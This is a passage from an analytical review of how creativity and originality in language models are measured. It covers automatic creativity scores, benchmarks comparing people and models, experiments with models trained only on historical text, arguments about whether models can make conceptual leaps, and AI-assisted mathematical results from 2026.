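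Here q is a quality score from another model, q₀ is a threshold, and τ controls how sharply the result changes near the threshold. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the score into a factor between 0 and 1. An answer at the threshold gets 0.5, and one far below it gets almost 0. Multiplying the two parts gives low scores to both well-written clichés and original nonsense.

Suppose someone asks for a new use for an old bicycle tyre. Two possible answers are a mirror frame and edging for a mushroom bed. The table gives invented distances between each answer and two reference sets: the model's usual answers and the suggestions on a craft website.

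| Answer | Quality factor | Distance from usual answers | Creativity | Distance from website | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror frame | 0.88 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Mushroom bed | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

The mirror frame is more original than the mushroom bed when both are compared with the model's usual answers, but less original when both are compared with the website. Comparing people with models therefore requires a reference set that is fair to both. If the set contains only answers from models, an ordinary human answer may look original just because people tend to answer differently from models.

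Using the mean distance can also give a copied answer a high originality score. If ten reference answers are all 0.8 apart, an exact copy of one of them has a mean distance of (0 + 9 × 0.8)/10 = 0.72. Its distance to the nearest reference answer would be zero, which is the correct score for a copy.

### What the automatic scores measure

Researchers use several other scores that a computer can calculate without human raters.

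| Score | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of word sequences (n-grams) | A text and a large collection of web text | The share of words in sequences that the collection lacks | Rewards unusual wording for ordinary ideas |
| Perplexity | A text and a language model | How improbable the text is according to the model | Gives gibberish a very high score |
| Syntactic templates | A text and a list of common sentence patterns | How often the text uses those patterns | Penalises new ideas in conventional sentences |
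| Semantic distance | Words or ideas and their embeddings | How far apart they are in meaning | Rewards unrelated items that form no idea |
| Judgement by a model | A text and marking instructions | A mark | Depends on the wording of the instructions |

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested all five on sets of texts that should differ in creativity. They compared 150 story plots by people with 150 by language models, and 573 unconventional solutions to practical problems with conventional ones. They also compared 513 papers that a machine-learning conference accepted in 2024 with 513 that it rejected, after controlling for soundness and presentation. The Creativity Index in the table measures overlap with web text. Each pair of figures lists the set that should be more creative first. Its figure should be higher, except for templates, where it should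 be lower.

| Score | Plots: human / model | Solutions: unconventional / conventional | Papers: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common template (%) | 77.3 / 96.7 | 38.7 / 31.9 | 54.6 / 63.2 |
| Semantic distance | 0.447 / 0.421 | 0.402 / 0.402 | 0.420 / 0.435 |
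| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

No score distinguished all three pairs correctly. The semantic-distance figures are the least certain, because they come from only 30 texts of each kind. Templates did show that in the models' plots, someone's life often "takes a turn" when they meet someone. But this is a weakness of style, and avoiding it would not necessarily improve the idea behind the plot.

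The Creativity Index also depends on which lengths of word sequence it counts. With one collection of web text, human plots scored 0.48 and model plots 0.26 when the index counted only five-word sequences. When it averaged over lengths from five to eleven words, the scores were 0.87 and 0.78, which reduced the difference from 0.22 to 0.09.

Models were inconsistent judges. When Lu and colleagues asked whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional, about 20% of the judgements contradicted each other. The models' marks for the contribution of papers had a correlation of only 0.159 with those of human reviewers. When the researchers required high marks for both logic and originality, only three of the 150 human plots and none of the models' plots passed.

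The labels in this test are questionable. Lu and colleagues counted every human plot as creative and every model plot as uncreative, so a score could match those labels just by detecting machine-written prose. Conference acceptance is also only a rough guide to originality. When annotators compared 30 random pairs from each dataset, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time, so even a perfect measure of creativity probably wouldn't match the labels exactly.

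### Lists of unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) is the best-known test based on semantic distance. Test-takers list ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, such as "ocean", "mathematics" and "hammer". A program takes the first seven valid words and multiplies the average distance between their embeddings by 100, so seven words whose embeddings are all at right angles to each other would score 100.

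Psychologists designed the DAT for people, and even for them the evidence of its construct validity is modest. DAT scores correlate at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 with scores on a test of finding unusual uses for everyday objects. Scores on the unusual-uses test correlate at only about 0.2 with people's own reports of their creative achievements.

In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (May 2026), Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues checked whether the DAT and similar tests predict how models score on seven benchmarks, which cover creative writing, variety of answers, combination of ideas and scientific ideas. They tested 55 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from ten providers. To separate creativity from general ability, they also calculated how well each test predicted the part of a benchmark score that MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, could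 not predict.

The DAT was the best predictor of creative writing. Its correlations with three writing benchmarks ranged from 0.49 to 0.76, and from 0.39 to 0.68 after the correction for general ability. But two of those benchmarks use language models as judges, so part of what the DAT predicts may be which texts those models rate highly. The Remote Associates Test, which involves finding a word that links three others ("cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake"), also predicted creative writing before the correction. Afterwards, its correlations fell to between 0.08 and 0.28 and were no longer significant.

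The correction limits how high a test's correlation with a benchmark can be. Scores on one writing benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, so even a test that predicted the benchmark perfectly could have a corrected correlation of at most √(1 − 0.87²) ≈ 0.49. It is hard to use a benchmark so closely correlated with general ability to show that a test measures something else.

None of the tests predicted whether a model gives varied answers to a repeated prompt. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score, but 39 of its 40 lists included "quasar". All 40 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's lists included "justice". A model can therefore score well by repeating one good list almost word for word. A simple program that chose words by their distances in the embedding, without a language model, scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for the models.

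The most direct evidence that DAT scores can mislead comes from *CreativityNeuro*, in which Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) altered six small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. One method, activation steering, added a fixed vector to the network's internal state. The other amplified weights that were more important for creative prompts than for ordinary ones. Both methods raised the models' DAT scores to about the 94th percentile of human scores.

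The researchers then had 720 people rate the models' ideas for using everyday objects and for game-show challenges. Amplifying the weights raised originality by about 0.4 standard deviations on both tasks, but activation steering did not reliably raise it, even though the two methods had the same effect on the DAT. On the everyday-objects task, amplifying the weights also made the ideas less useful, and the standard definition of creativity requires both originality and usefulness.

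### People and models combining ideas

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Kombine, a benchmark that tests combinatorial creativity more directly. The current version compares 75 people with 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so its results date from late 2026. The benchmark has three tasks, and each item is a pair of unrelated things.

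In the association task, the player links a pair of things through a chain of true statements. Claude Opus 5 linked radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", which is about van Gogh, who painted *The Starry Night*. In the analogy task, the player finds a structure the two things share and uses it to invent something. Claude Fable 5 likened barnacles on a whale's skin to dust mites on a mattress cover, and turned the vacuum cleaner into a "whale groomer drone". In the blending task, the player finds an abstract description that fits both things and merges them into a new concept.

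| Task | Valid answers from people (%) | Average for the 35 models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 22.1 | 59.0 |
| Analogy | 32.9 | 53.4 |
| Blending | 12.8 | 43.4 |

People did worse than nearly every model on each task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on association and analogy, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on blending. Models failed at blending mostly because their abstract description fitted only one of the two things. When the description was valid, they produced a coherent concept 97.1% of the time.

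So the capability gap is negative on this benchmark, but part of the models' lead probably comes from knowledge. Knowing many facts makes it easier to connect two random things by true statements, and the participants were ordinary English speakers recruited online. People found analogy easier than association, while models found association easier, which fits this explanation. Kombine also gives invalid answers zero for originality and gives zero for any item a participant skips, so we can't tell from the totals whether people's valid answers were more original than the models'. Three language models decided which analogies and blends were valid, and even when all three agreed, human judges agreed with them only 75% of the time.

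Kombine doesn't test whether anyone can use the ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, June 2025) describes a study that did. It used research ideas about language models that experts had already scored, 19 from human researchers and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si, Hashimoto and Yang assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and wrote short papers on the results. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores run from 1 to 10.

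| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the work, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores then fell significantly more. The human ideas ended up ahead, though with only 43 ideas, none of the final differences was significant. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, they found significant differences on everything but novelty. But several reviews of the same paper aren't independent evidence about the ideas, so the more cautious analysis, which counts each idea once, is better.

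Reviewers who saw a completed project rated the model's ideas as less novel than reviewers who had read only a proposal did. This is the strangest result, because the central methods hadn't changed. Perhaps an impressive description had made familiar methods seem new. In any case, experts' ratings of originality depend on more than the idea, which is a problem for every test that relies on written proposals. The result comes from one old model, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

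### Scale and sameness

Larger models generally know more and make fewer mistakes, but they aren't necessarily more original. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2026) tests this on programming. Its 1,308 combination tasks require a program that merges methods from different fields. Its 551 exploration tasks forbid the method that previously solved a problem, and then forbid the next one too. A program's creativity is its quality (1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't) multiplied by its novelty, which is its distance from one or more reference programs.

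In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models wrote more correct programs, but the novelty of their programs levelled off or fell. Larger models scored higher on creativity mainly because more of their programs worked, and size helped more with combination than with exploration. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, solved less than 60% of either kind of problem. Letting a model reason before answering improved exploration but made almost no difference to combination.

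Whether model size helps combination more than exploration depends on whether improvement is measured in points or as a ratio. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.168 for combination and 0.0146 for exploration, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.509 and 0.168. Gemini's lead in points was larger for combination, but its score was about three times Qwen's for combination and more than eleven times Qwen's for exploration. The models come from different companies, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size.

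The reference programs also affect the result. In exploration, novelty is a program's distance from the reference solution to the original problem. A programmer who meets the new restriction with a tiny change will therefore score lower than one who rewrites everything, although many people would call the tiny change more ingenious. CreativeBench compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether people become less original as they become more skilled.

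Different models also often produce similar ideas. Schapiro and colleagues compared the 2,070 concepts that the models generated in Kombine, and counted two concepts for the same item as near-duplicates if they shared at least two properties. By this standard, 19.9% of the concepts had a near-duplicate from another model. For opera and documentary film, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a "testimony opera" and Gemini 3.7 Flash a "docu-opera", both with archival footage and melodies based on speech.

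The duplication rate was 37.3% for blends but 2.6% for analogies, and models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to duplicate each other as models from different companies. Each invention had up to 34 chances of a match, which makes a rate of one in five less surprising. To tell whether models are more alike than people, researchers would need the rate among 35 people who had worked on the same items.

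Training probably causes some of the sameness. Schapiro and colleagues gave the DAT to five models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Their average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. Albalak and colleagues describe a "creative paradox" that may contribute to this. Rewarding a model for a creative answer makes it more likely to repeat that answer, which is then no longer new.

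To avoid this, they trained a separate model to write a short hint about how to approach each prompt, and left the answering model's weights unchanged. With hints, an average of 22.8 out of 64 answers from Qwen3-8B were novel, good and different from each other, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the answering model directly. The same hints increased the number of distinct answers from four commercial models by 4.5 to 10 times, without reducing quality.

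These models could therefore give far more varied answers than they normally do. Anyone who uses the similarity of their answers as evidence of a gap has to decide whether to allow such hints, just as ARC Prize had to decide which harness to use. People also give more unusual answers when asked to be creative, so a fair test would encourage people and models in the same way.

### Whether model creativity is derivative

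Budd and Scarfe accept that language models produce new combinations but consider them derivative. In their view, a derivative system pieces existing material together with little understanding, whereas an inspired creator understands how an idea developed and can extend it. They call combinatorial creativity "quasi-creativity" at best. Their distinction depends on how a work is made, so two identical works could differ in how creative they are.

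Their best evidence that the process matters comes from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing among variants. In the network behind a picture of a skull, changing some parameters opened and closed the mouth, and changing others made the eyes wink. When researchers trained the same kind of network directly on a finished picture, it produced almost the same image but had no such organisation. A test of the finished picture alone would miss this difference. But the experiment used small image networks, so it doesn't establish that large language models are equally disorganised.

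They also argue that models produce new things only by accident, because a model that did perfectly in training would reproduce its training data. Kamb and Ganguli's theory supports this premise for image models. However, how an ability arose doesn't determine how good it is. For example, people can prove theorems even though evolution didn't select human brains for that.

The essay also cites evidence about outputs. One study found that professional writers had a higher Creativity Index than ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, but Lu and colleagues have since found that the index mostly reflects wording. A test by Melanie Mitchell from October 2025 is more relevant to understanding. She asked o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve simple puzzles like ARC's and state the rules. The best model solved 77.7% and people solved 73%, but the models' correct answers relied more often than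 people's on rules the puzzles' designers hadn't intended. Budd and Scarfe acknowledge that newer models might do better.

Under their own standard for originating an idea, models also deserve some credit. The standard is that an idea originates in a system if the system reliably produces ideas of that sort. A monkey that types *Hamlet* by chance fails it, and so does a program whose user has to sift a thousand outputs for one good line. In Kombine, the models gave valid answers for about half of the items, without anyone picking out the best attempts. In ARC-AGI-3, they figured out how unfamiliar games worked. Neither result proves deep understanding, but both are hard to explain as failed attempts at copying.

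The essay dates from January 2026, before that year's most important mathematical results, so Budd and Scarfe could still quote the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that reasoning models had told mathematicians nothing profound that they didn't already know. They credited AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, with real discoveries, such as a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices in 48 multiplications instead of 49. But in AlphaEvolve a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator scores them, and Budd and Scarfe think the evaluator supplies the understanding that the model lacks. In Wiggins's terms, the model contributes to T and people provide E.

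People rely on outside checks too, but Budd and Scarfe reply that people also have taste, which lets them recognise a promising idea before anyone has tested it. The poor performance of models as judges supports this view, at least for the models of 2025. But experts' taste wasn't very reliable either. Si and colleagues found that the scores experts gave ideas before they were carried out mostly correlated only weakly with the scores afterwards. A better test of taste would have people and models each choose the most promising ideas from the same untried set, and then carry out every idea in the set.

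Even a model that chose well might be recognising ideas it had read about. These tests compare a model's output with other answers, earlier programs or samples of web text, but not with its full training data. A high originality score can't rule out that the model copied the idea from that data.

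## Experiments that withhold an idea from the training data

To rule out copying, an experimenter can train a model on text that doesn't contain an idea and see whether the model reaches it. If it does, the idea is originary for that model, even if people have long known it. This tests Benson-Tilsen's claim more directly than any originality score, but it usually requires training a model from scratch.

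Disguising a known idea is much cheaper than training a model without it. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms and give them to ordinary models. But a model may still recognise the idea. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which an open model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation. One pair was relativity and Lorentz's ether theory. The model was right in 87% of trials with the real names, but only 48% when the researchers had renamed everything, which is no better than guessing. Even after the renaming, it got the relativity pair right every time, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable under any names. Its accuracy on the other four pairs fell to 35%.

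*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that asking a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events.

### Rules the model never saw written down

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which Demski cited, Treutlein and colleagues withheld something smaller. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extra training on facts that each revealed only a little about a hidden rule or object. In the experiment with the unnamed function, the model could also compute the function's inverse. In another experiment, the training text gave distances between an unnamed city and well-known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, with no examples in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. The results were unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated rules.

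Benson-Tilsen's objection, that the model only labelled something it already had, is clearly true of Paris. It is less clearly true of functions, but a model that can multiply and add already has everything it needs to build 3x + 2. The experiment shows that a model can extract an explicit rule from scattered results, which is part of what scientists do. To answer the objection, though, experimenters would have to keep the concept out of pre-training as well.

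### Removing angular momentum

Benson-Tilsen suggested withholding the idea of angular momentum, which measures how much a body is turning around a point. If the body is moving at right angles to the line from that point, its angular momentum is its distance from the point times its momentum. Angular momentum stays constant unless something twists the body around that point. So if a comet is moving at 41 km/s when it is closest to the Sun, and the far end of its orbit is 20 times as far away, it will be moving at about 2 km/s there.

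In his experiment, developers would delete everything about angular momentum from the training data but keep what it says about momentum and rotation. They would then give the model some examples and time to think, and ask it questions about angular momentum. He said correct answers would surprise him, because he considers angular momentum a new concept in a way that "red and smaller than a microwave" isn't.

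A commenter expected that a reasoning model would notice after a few problems that position and momentum keep combining in the same way (as the cross product r × p). Benson-Tilsen replied that this wouldn't surprise him very much, and that his example was underspecified. Physicists had worked on angular momentum in detail before anyone explicitly developed the cross product, so a model whose training data includes the cross product has a tool that they lacked.

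Kepler's second law causes a similar problem. The law is that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which is another way of stating that angular momentum is conserved. Deleting it from the training data would also delete a good deal of astronomy. Removing a concept more thoroughly leaves the model with less to reason with. Nobody seems to have run the experiment.

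### Models that know nothing after a certain date

If developers train a model only on text written before an idea existed, they don't have to decide which passages depend on that idea. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make an Einstein-style breakthrough. Developers would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could rediscover general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

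Several groups have trained models on old text. The largest model in the table below is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900 for his Machina Mirabilis project, and *GPT-1905* describes a similar model with a slightly later cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, mostly on books from Harvard's library (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They also asked several of these models about 1,744 historical events. The last two columns show the share of events each model could add correct information about, separately for events before and after its cutoff.

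| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (billions) | Training text (billions of tokens) | Earlier events (%) | Later events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | – | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | – | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 | 40 | – | – |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 54 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 | 80 | – | – |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 260 | 53.3 | 0.9 |

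Hla tried to get his model to produce discoveries made after its training texts were written. He described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. The model mostly failed, imitating the phrases of old texts without understanding the physics, but Zhang reports that it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Even that answer may not have been original, because George Stokes had explained X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the late 1890s, and the model could have copied the idea from him.

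Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether models can arrive at inventions that came after their training data, such as the helicopter and the Turing machine, but they report no such test. The writer Robin Sloan tried something similar informally, asking talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic. Claude Shannon showed in 1937 that they do. Talkie replied that the propositions of logic "do not admit of any illustrations drawn from electricity". Sloan considers the test unfair, because nobody had trained talkie to reason at length.

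### How later knowledge gets in

TypewriterLM gave answers that mentioned the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to volumes in long-running series, which the library's records dated by the year the series began. Talkie's output includes some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Modern editions of old books also contain new introductions and footnotes. When Levine and colleagues used modern AI models to transcribe scanned pages, the models sometimes inserted modern facts.

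The percentages in the table probably understate the leaks, because models don't recall everything in their training data. Talkie recalled 53.3% of the earlier events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, about 0.9/0.533 ≈ 1.7% of the later events were in its training data. The true share could be higher, since leaked events probably appear in fewer documents than earlier events and so are harder to recall, or lower if some answers were lucky guesses. One misdated physics textbook might be enough to spoil a test of general relativity.

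Modern knowledge can also enter after pre-training, when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude to score talkie's answers, and a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after this stage. GPT-1900 learned from answers that modern models had written freely. To keep modern knowledge out, Luo and colleagues took answers only from old documents and rejected any that used words missing from the source passage, apart from common function words.

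Hla's project shows how hard it is to keep later text out of the training data. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the project's standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and the project trained a cleaner one. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) instead uses models that may already contain knowledge from after the cutoff date. It strictly controls which documents they can look up, but treats later knowledge in their weights as a risk to declare and audit.

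### Weak models

A model that can't do school science is unlikely to invent general relativity. Without instruction tuning, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6% on the harder part of a multiple-choice test of grade-school science, where guessing gives about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%, also without instruction tuning.

Poor transcription is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old text was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. They also showed talkie a few Python programs and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For instance, it changed a plus sign to a minus to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

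Levine and colleagues think they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. But Einstein had read far less than any of these models. If a model needs a trillion tokens before the test is worth running, that supports the claim that models learn less efficiently than people, whether or not the model finds the theory.

### Zahavy's argument that models can't jump

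Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that models would fail for a deeper reason. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He grants that models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but says that neither could have produced general relativity.

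Before 1915, the only known anomaly in Newton's theory of gravity was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns from its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Deduction couldn't have supplied the axioms of general relativity either, because deduction starts from axioms.

Zahavy says Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle, which states that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent, by imagining physical experiences. For example, someone in a sealed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. Zahavy argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of jumping from such experiences to a principle because they have no physical experience to draw on. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

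A rough calculation supports his point about scarce data. Mercury's unexplained drift is about 43 arcseconds, or 0.012 degrees, per century. In that time the planet travels through about 149,000 degrees, so the error is less than one part in ten million. Adding this one number to Newton's theory would patch it, and stating the number to two digits takes about seven bits. General relativity takes far more than seven bits to write down, so Newton's theory with the patch is the better choice if the aim is only to compress the orbits known in 1911.

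But Einstein was trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity as well as explain orbits. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that a conflict between theories motivated Einstein, and thinks an AI could find such a conflict in the literature. Having to fit the two theories together constrains the answer much more than seven bits of data do. The data also mattered later, since by 1915 Einstein knew that his 1913 theory got Mercury's orbit wrong.

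Zahavy considers the reply that Einstein was compressing theories rather than data. He answers that the simplicity appeared only at the end, after years of complicated and mistaken equations. This is a good objection to a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but a search can allow complexity to increase for a while.

Scarce data also doesn't imply that models can't form hypotheses. Zahavy says that ARC puzzles require an abductive leap because they give too few examples for statistical induction. By that standard, models have since made many leaps in ARC-AGI-3, where they also had to act to discover the rules. Those rules mostly involve familiar concepts, so the results don't show that a model could find something like the equivalence principle. But given these results, Zahavy's argument depends mainly on the claim that physical experience is necessary. Experience is not sufficient,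 since people had felt themselves fall for thousands of years without discovering the principle. A model can read descriptions of falling and write its own simulations, and only an experiment could show whether that is enough.

Zahavy also cites a 2025 experiment in which Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a network on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law. The network's predictions implied different, incorrect laws of gravity for different planetary systems. This shows that learning to predict doesn't guarantee finding the law. But the researchers trained the network only to predict orbits, whereas a reasoning model can at least try to propose laws and test them.

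### Hints and partial answers

Hassabis's 1911 cutoff is too late to test Zahavy's claim, which would need a cutoff before late 1907. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that gravity bends light, so a complete collection of physics up to 1911 would include the jump. A model trained on that collection would still have to find curved spacetime and the equations that govern it. That is an enormous task, but Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the equations from Einstein's assumptions.

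Those papers may be missing from current models' training data anyway, because the text is mostly English and Einstein wrote in German. Much of what he could read is missing for the same reason. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) notes that short German accounts of Lorentz's theory were available in Bern, where Einstein lived, before he submitted his 1905 paper on relativity.

The prompt can also reveal the idea. Hla told his model about Einstein's thought experiment with the box (an elevator in his version), which already contains most of the equivalence principle. Even asking about the photoelectric effect is a hint, since a physicist in 1900 didn't know which of many puzzling observations would matter. Sloan's question to talkie named both halves of Shannon's idea, so even a "yes" would have shown little originality.

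Partial answers are hard to score. Lorentz had already published the main formulas of special relativity in 1904, and Einstein's contribution was largely a new account of what they meant. An examiner who checked only the formulas would give full marks to a model that copied Lorentz. With general relativity, Einstein's 1911 calculation gave about half the correct bending of light, and his 1913 theory gave Mercury's orbit a drift of 18 arcseconds per century instead of 43. A test that accepted only the finished theory of November 1915 would give no credit for either of these earlier steps.

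One solution is to score the parts separately. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides this kind of discovery into four steps and tests each in worlds with altered physics. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* instead judges a model's proposals by what scientists later did. This avoids relying on an examiner's taste, but it penalises good ideas that scientists neglected.

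### What success and failure would show

If a model trained only on data from before 1907 found general relativity without hints, that would refute the claim that models can't originate deep ideas. It wouldn't show how often models do so, or whether they could pick out the right theory from thousands of wrong ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also warns that later knowledge can leak in indirectly despite a cutoff, and calls success on an unsolved problem stronger evidence.

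Failure would be much harder to interpret, because the model might simply be too weak to understand the theory. To check this, experimenters could train a second copy on the same text plus Einstein's papers. They would learn almost nothing about originality from the first copy's failure to invent the theory unless the second copy could explain it and use it well.

A model's failure to find general relativity still wouldn't show that it was less creative than people in general, because hardly anyone could have found the theory either. Benson-Tilsen's claim is about an ability that practically every child has. To test that claim, experimenters should withhold easier concepts that many people reach without help, and give people and models the same materials.

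*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, as an alternative to historical tests. The training data cannot contain a law invented after it was collected, although the law's inventor will probably borrow from known physics. If AI systems found simple theories in such worlds, or rediscovered old theories in historical tests, but produced no comparable new theories in real physics, the obstacle might be physics itself. The remaining laws could be too complicated to find or impossible to test.

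## What the AI discoveries of 2026 show

A model can't copy an idea that nobody has had, so a real discovery can test originality even if nothing was withheld from the training data. But nobody designs discoveries as experiments. We mostly hear about the successes, and we have to work out who contributed what from the accounts of people with a stake in the answer.

In early 2025 there were few discoveries to examine. The researcher Cole Wyeth had claimed that language models could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods but couldn't do novel research. Demski thought this might be wrong and asked for examples of useful insights that were available only from models. One reply mentioned the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who admired a suggestion from OpenAI's o1-pro about why immune cells become exhausted when they fight tumours. But Unutmaz had told the model to draw on battle royale video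 games, and the suggestion was only a proposal. A Google system took two days to reach a hypothesis about drug-resistant bacteria that José Penadés's team had spent years on. It also proposed four other hypotheses, one of which the team hadn't considered.

The best example was probably FunSearch, in which a Google DeepMind language model helped find a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The set was new and easy to check, but the model had written millions of programs, and only a few of them produced it. One person replied to Demski that people can argue against any example of a novel insight.

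By the summer of 2026, that had become much harder. For any finite set of whole numbers, we can count the distinct sums and the distinct differences of two members. Mathematicians had known since 1969 that the number of sums is at most the square of the number of differences. But for over fifty years, even their best examples had barely more sums than the number of differences raised to the power 1.1. With help from Tencent's models, researchers found a construction showing that the power 2 in this bound cannot be lowered. For a million differences, a power of 1.1 means about four million sums and a power of 2 means a trillion.

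### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error in a standard formula for counting primes never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is too high by only 38,263. The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

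The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the proof in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument for an easier version of the hypothesis that concerns equations in finite number systems.

Stepanov wanted to show that such an equation can't have too many solutions. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero of multiplicity m, as x = 3 is a zero of multiplicity 2 of (x − 3)², there are at most D/m solutions. For example, if D = 1,000 and m = 10, there are at most 100. Stepanov's method uses differentiation to check for repeated zeros, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so it was unclear how to apply the method to ordinary primes.

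Alpöge started from a simplified "toy setting" that combined two quite different ideas, and guided the project to a similar situation in the real problem. He and Claude then considered a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link would imitate multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X links to handle primes up to X, or a million links for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and says Claude left him in awe tens of times.

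The project also drew on an argument that OpenAI released on 6 October, which Alpöge recognised as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. He had the full result 41 days later. The final argument was outside his speciality, because it uses a kind of symmetric function that he has little mastery of.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that current AI couldn't have solved it alone, because the solution required extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge confirms that he guided the work, but we can't tell from one successful collaboration whether his guidance was necessary. He also describes steps that he probably couldn't have supplied himself.

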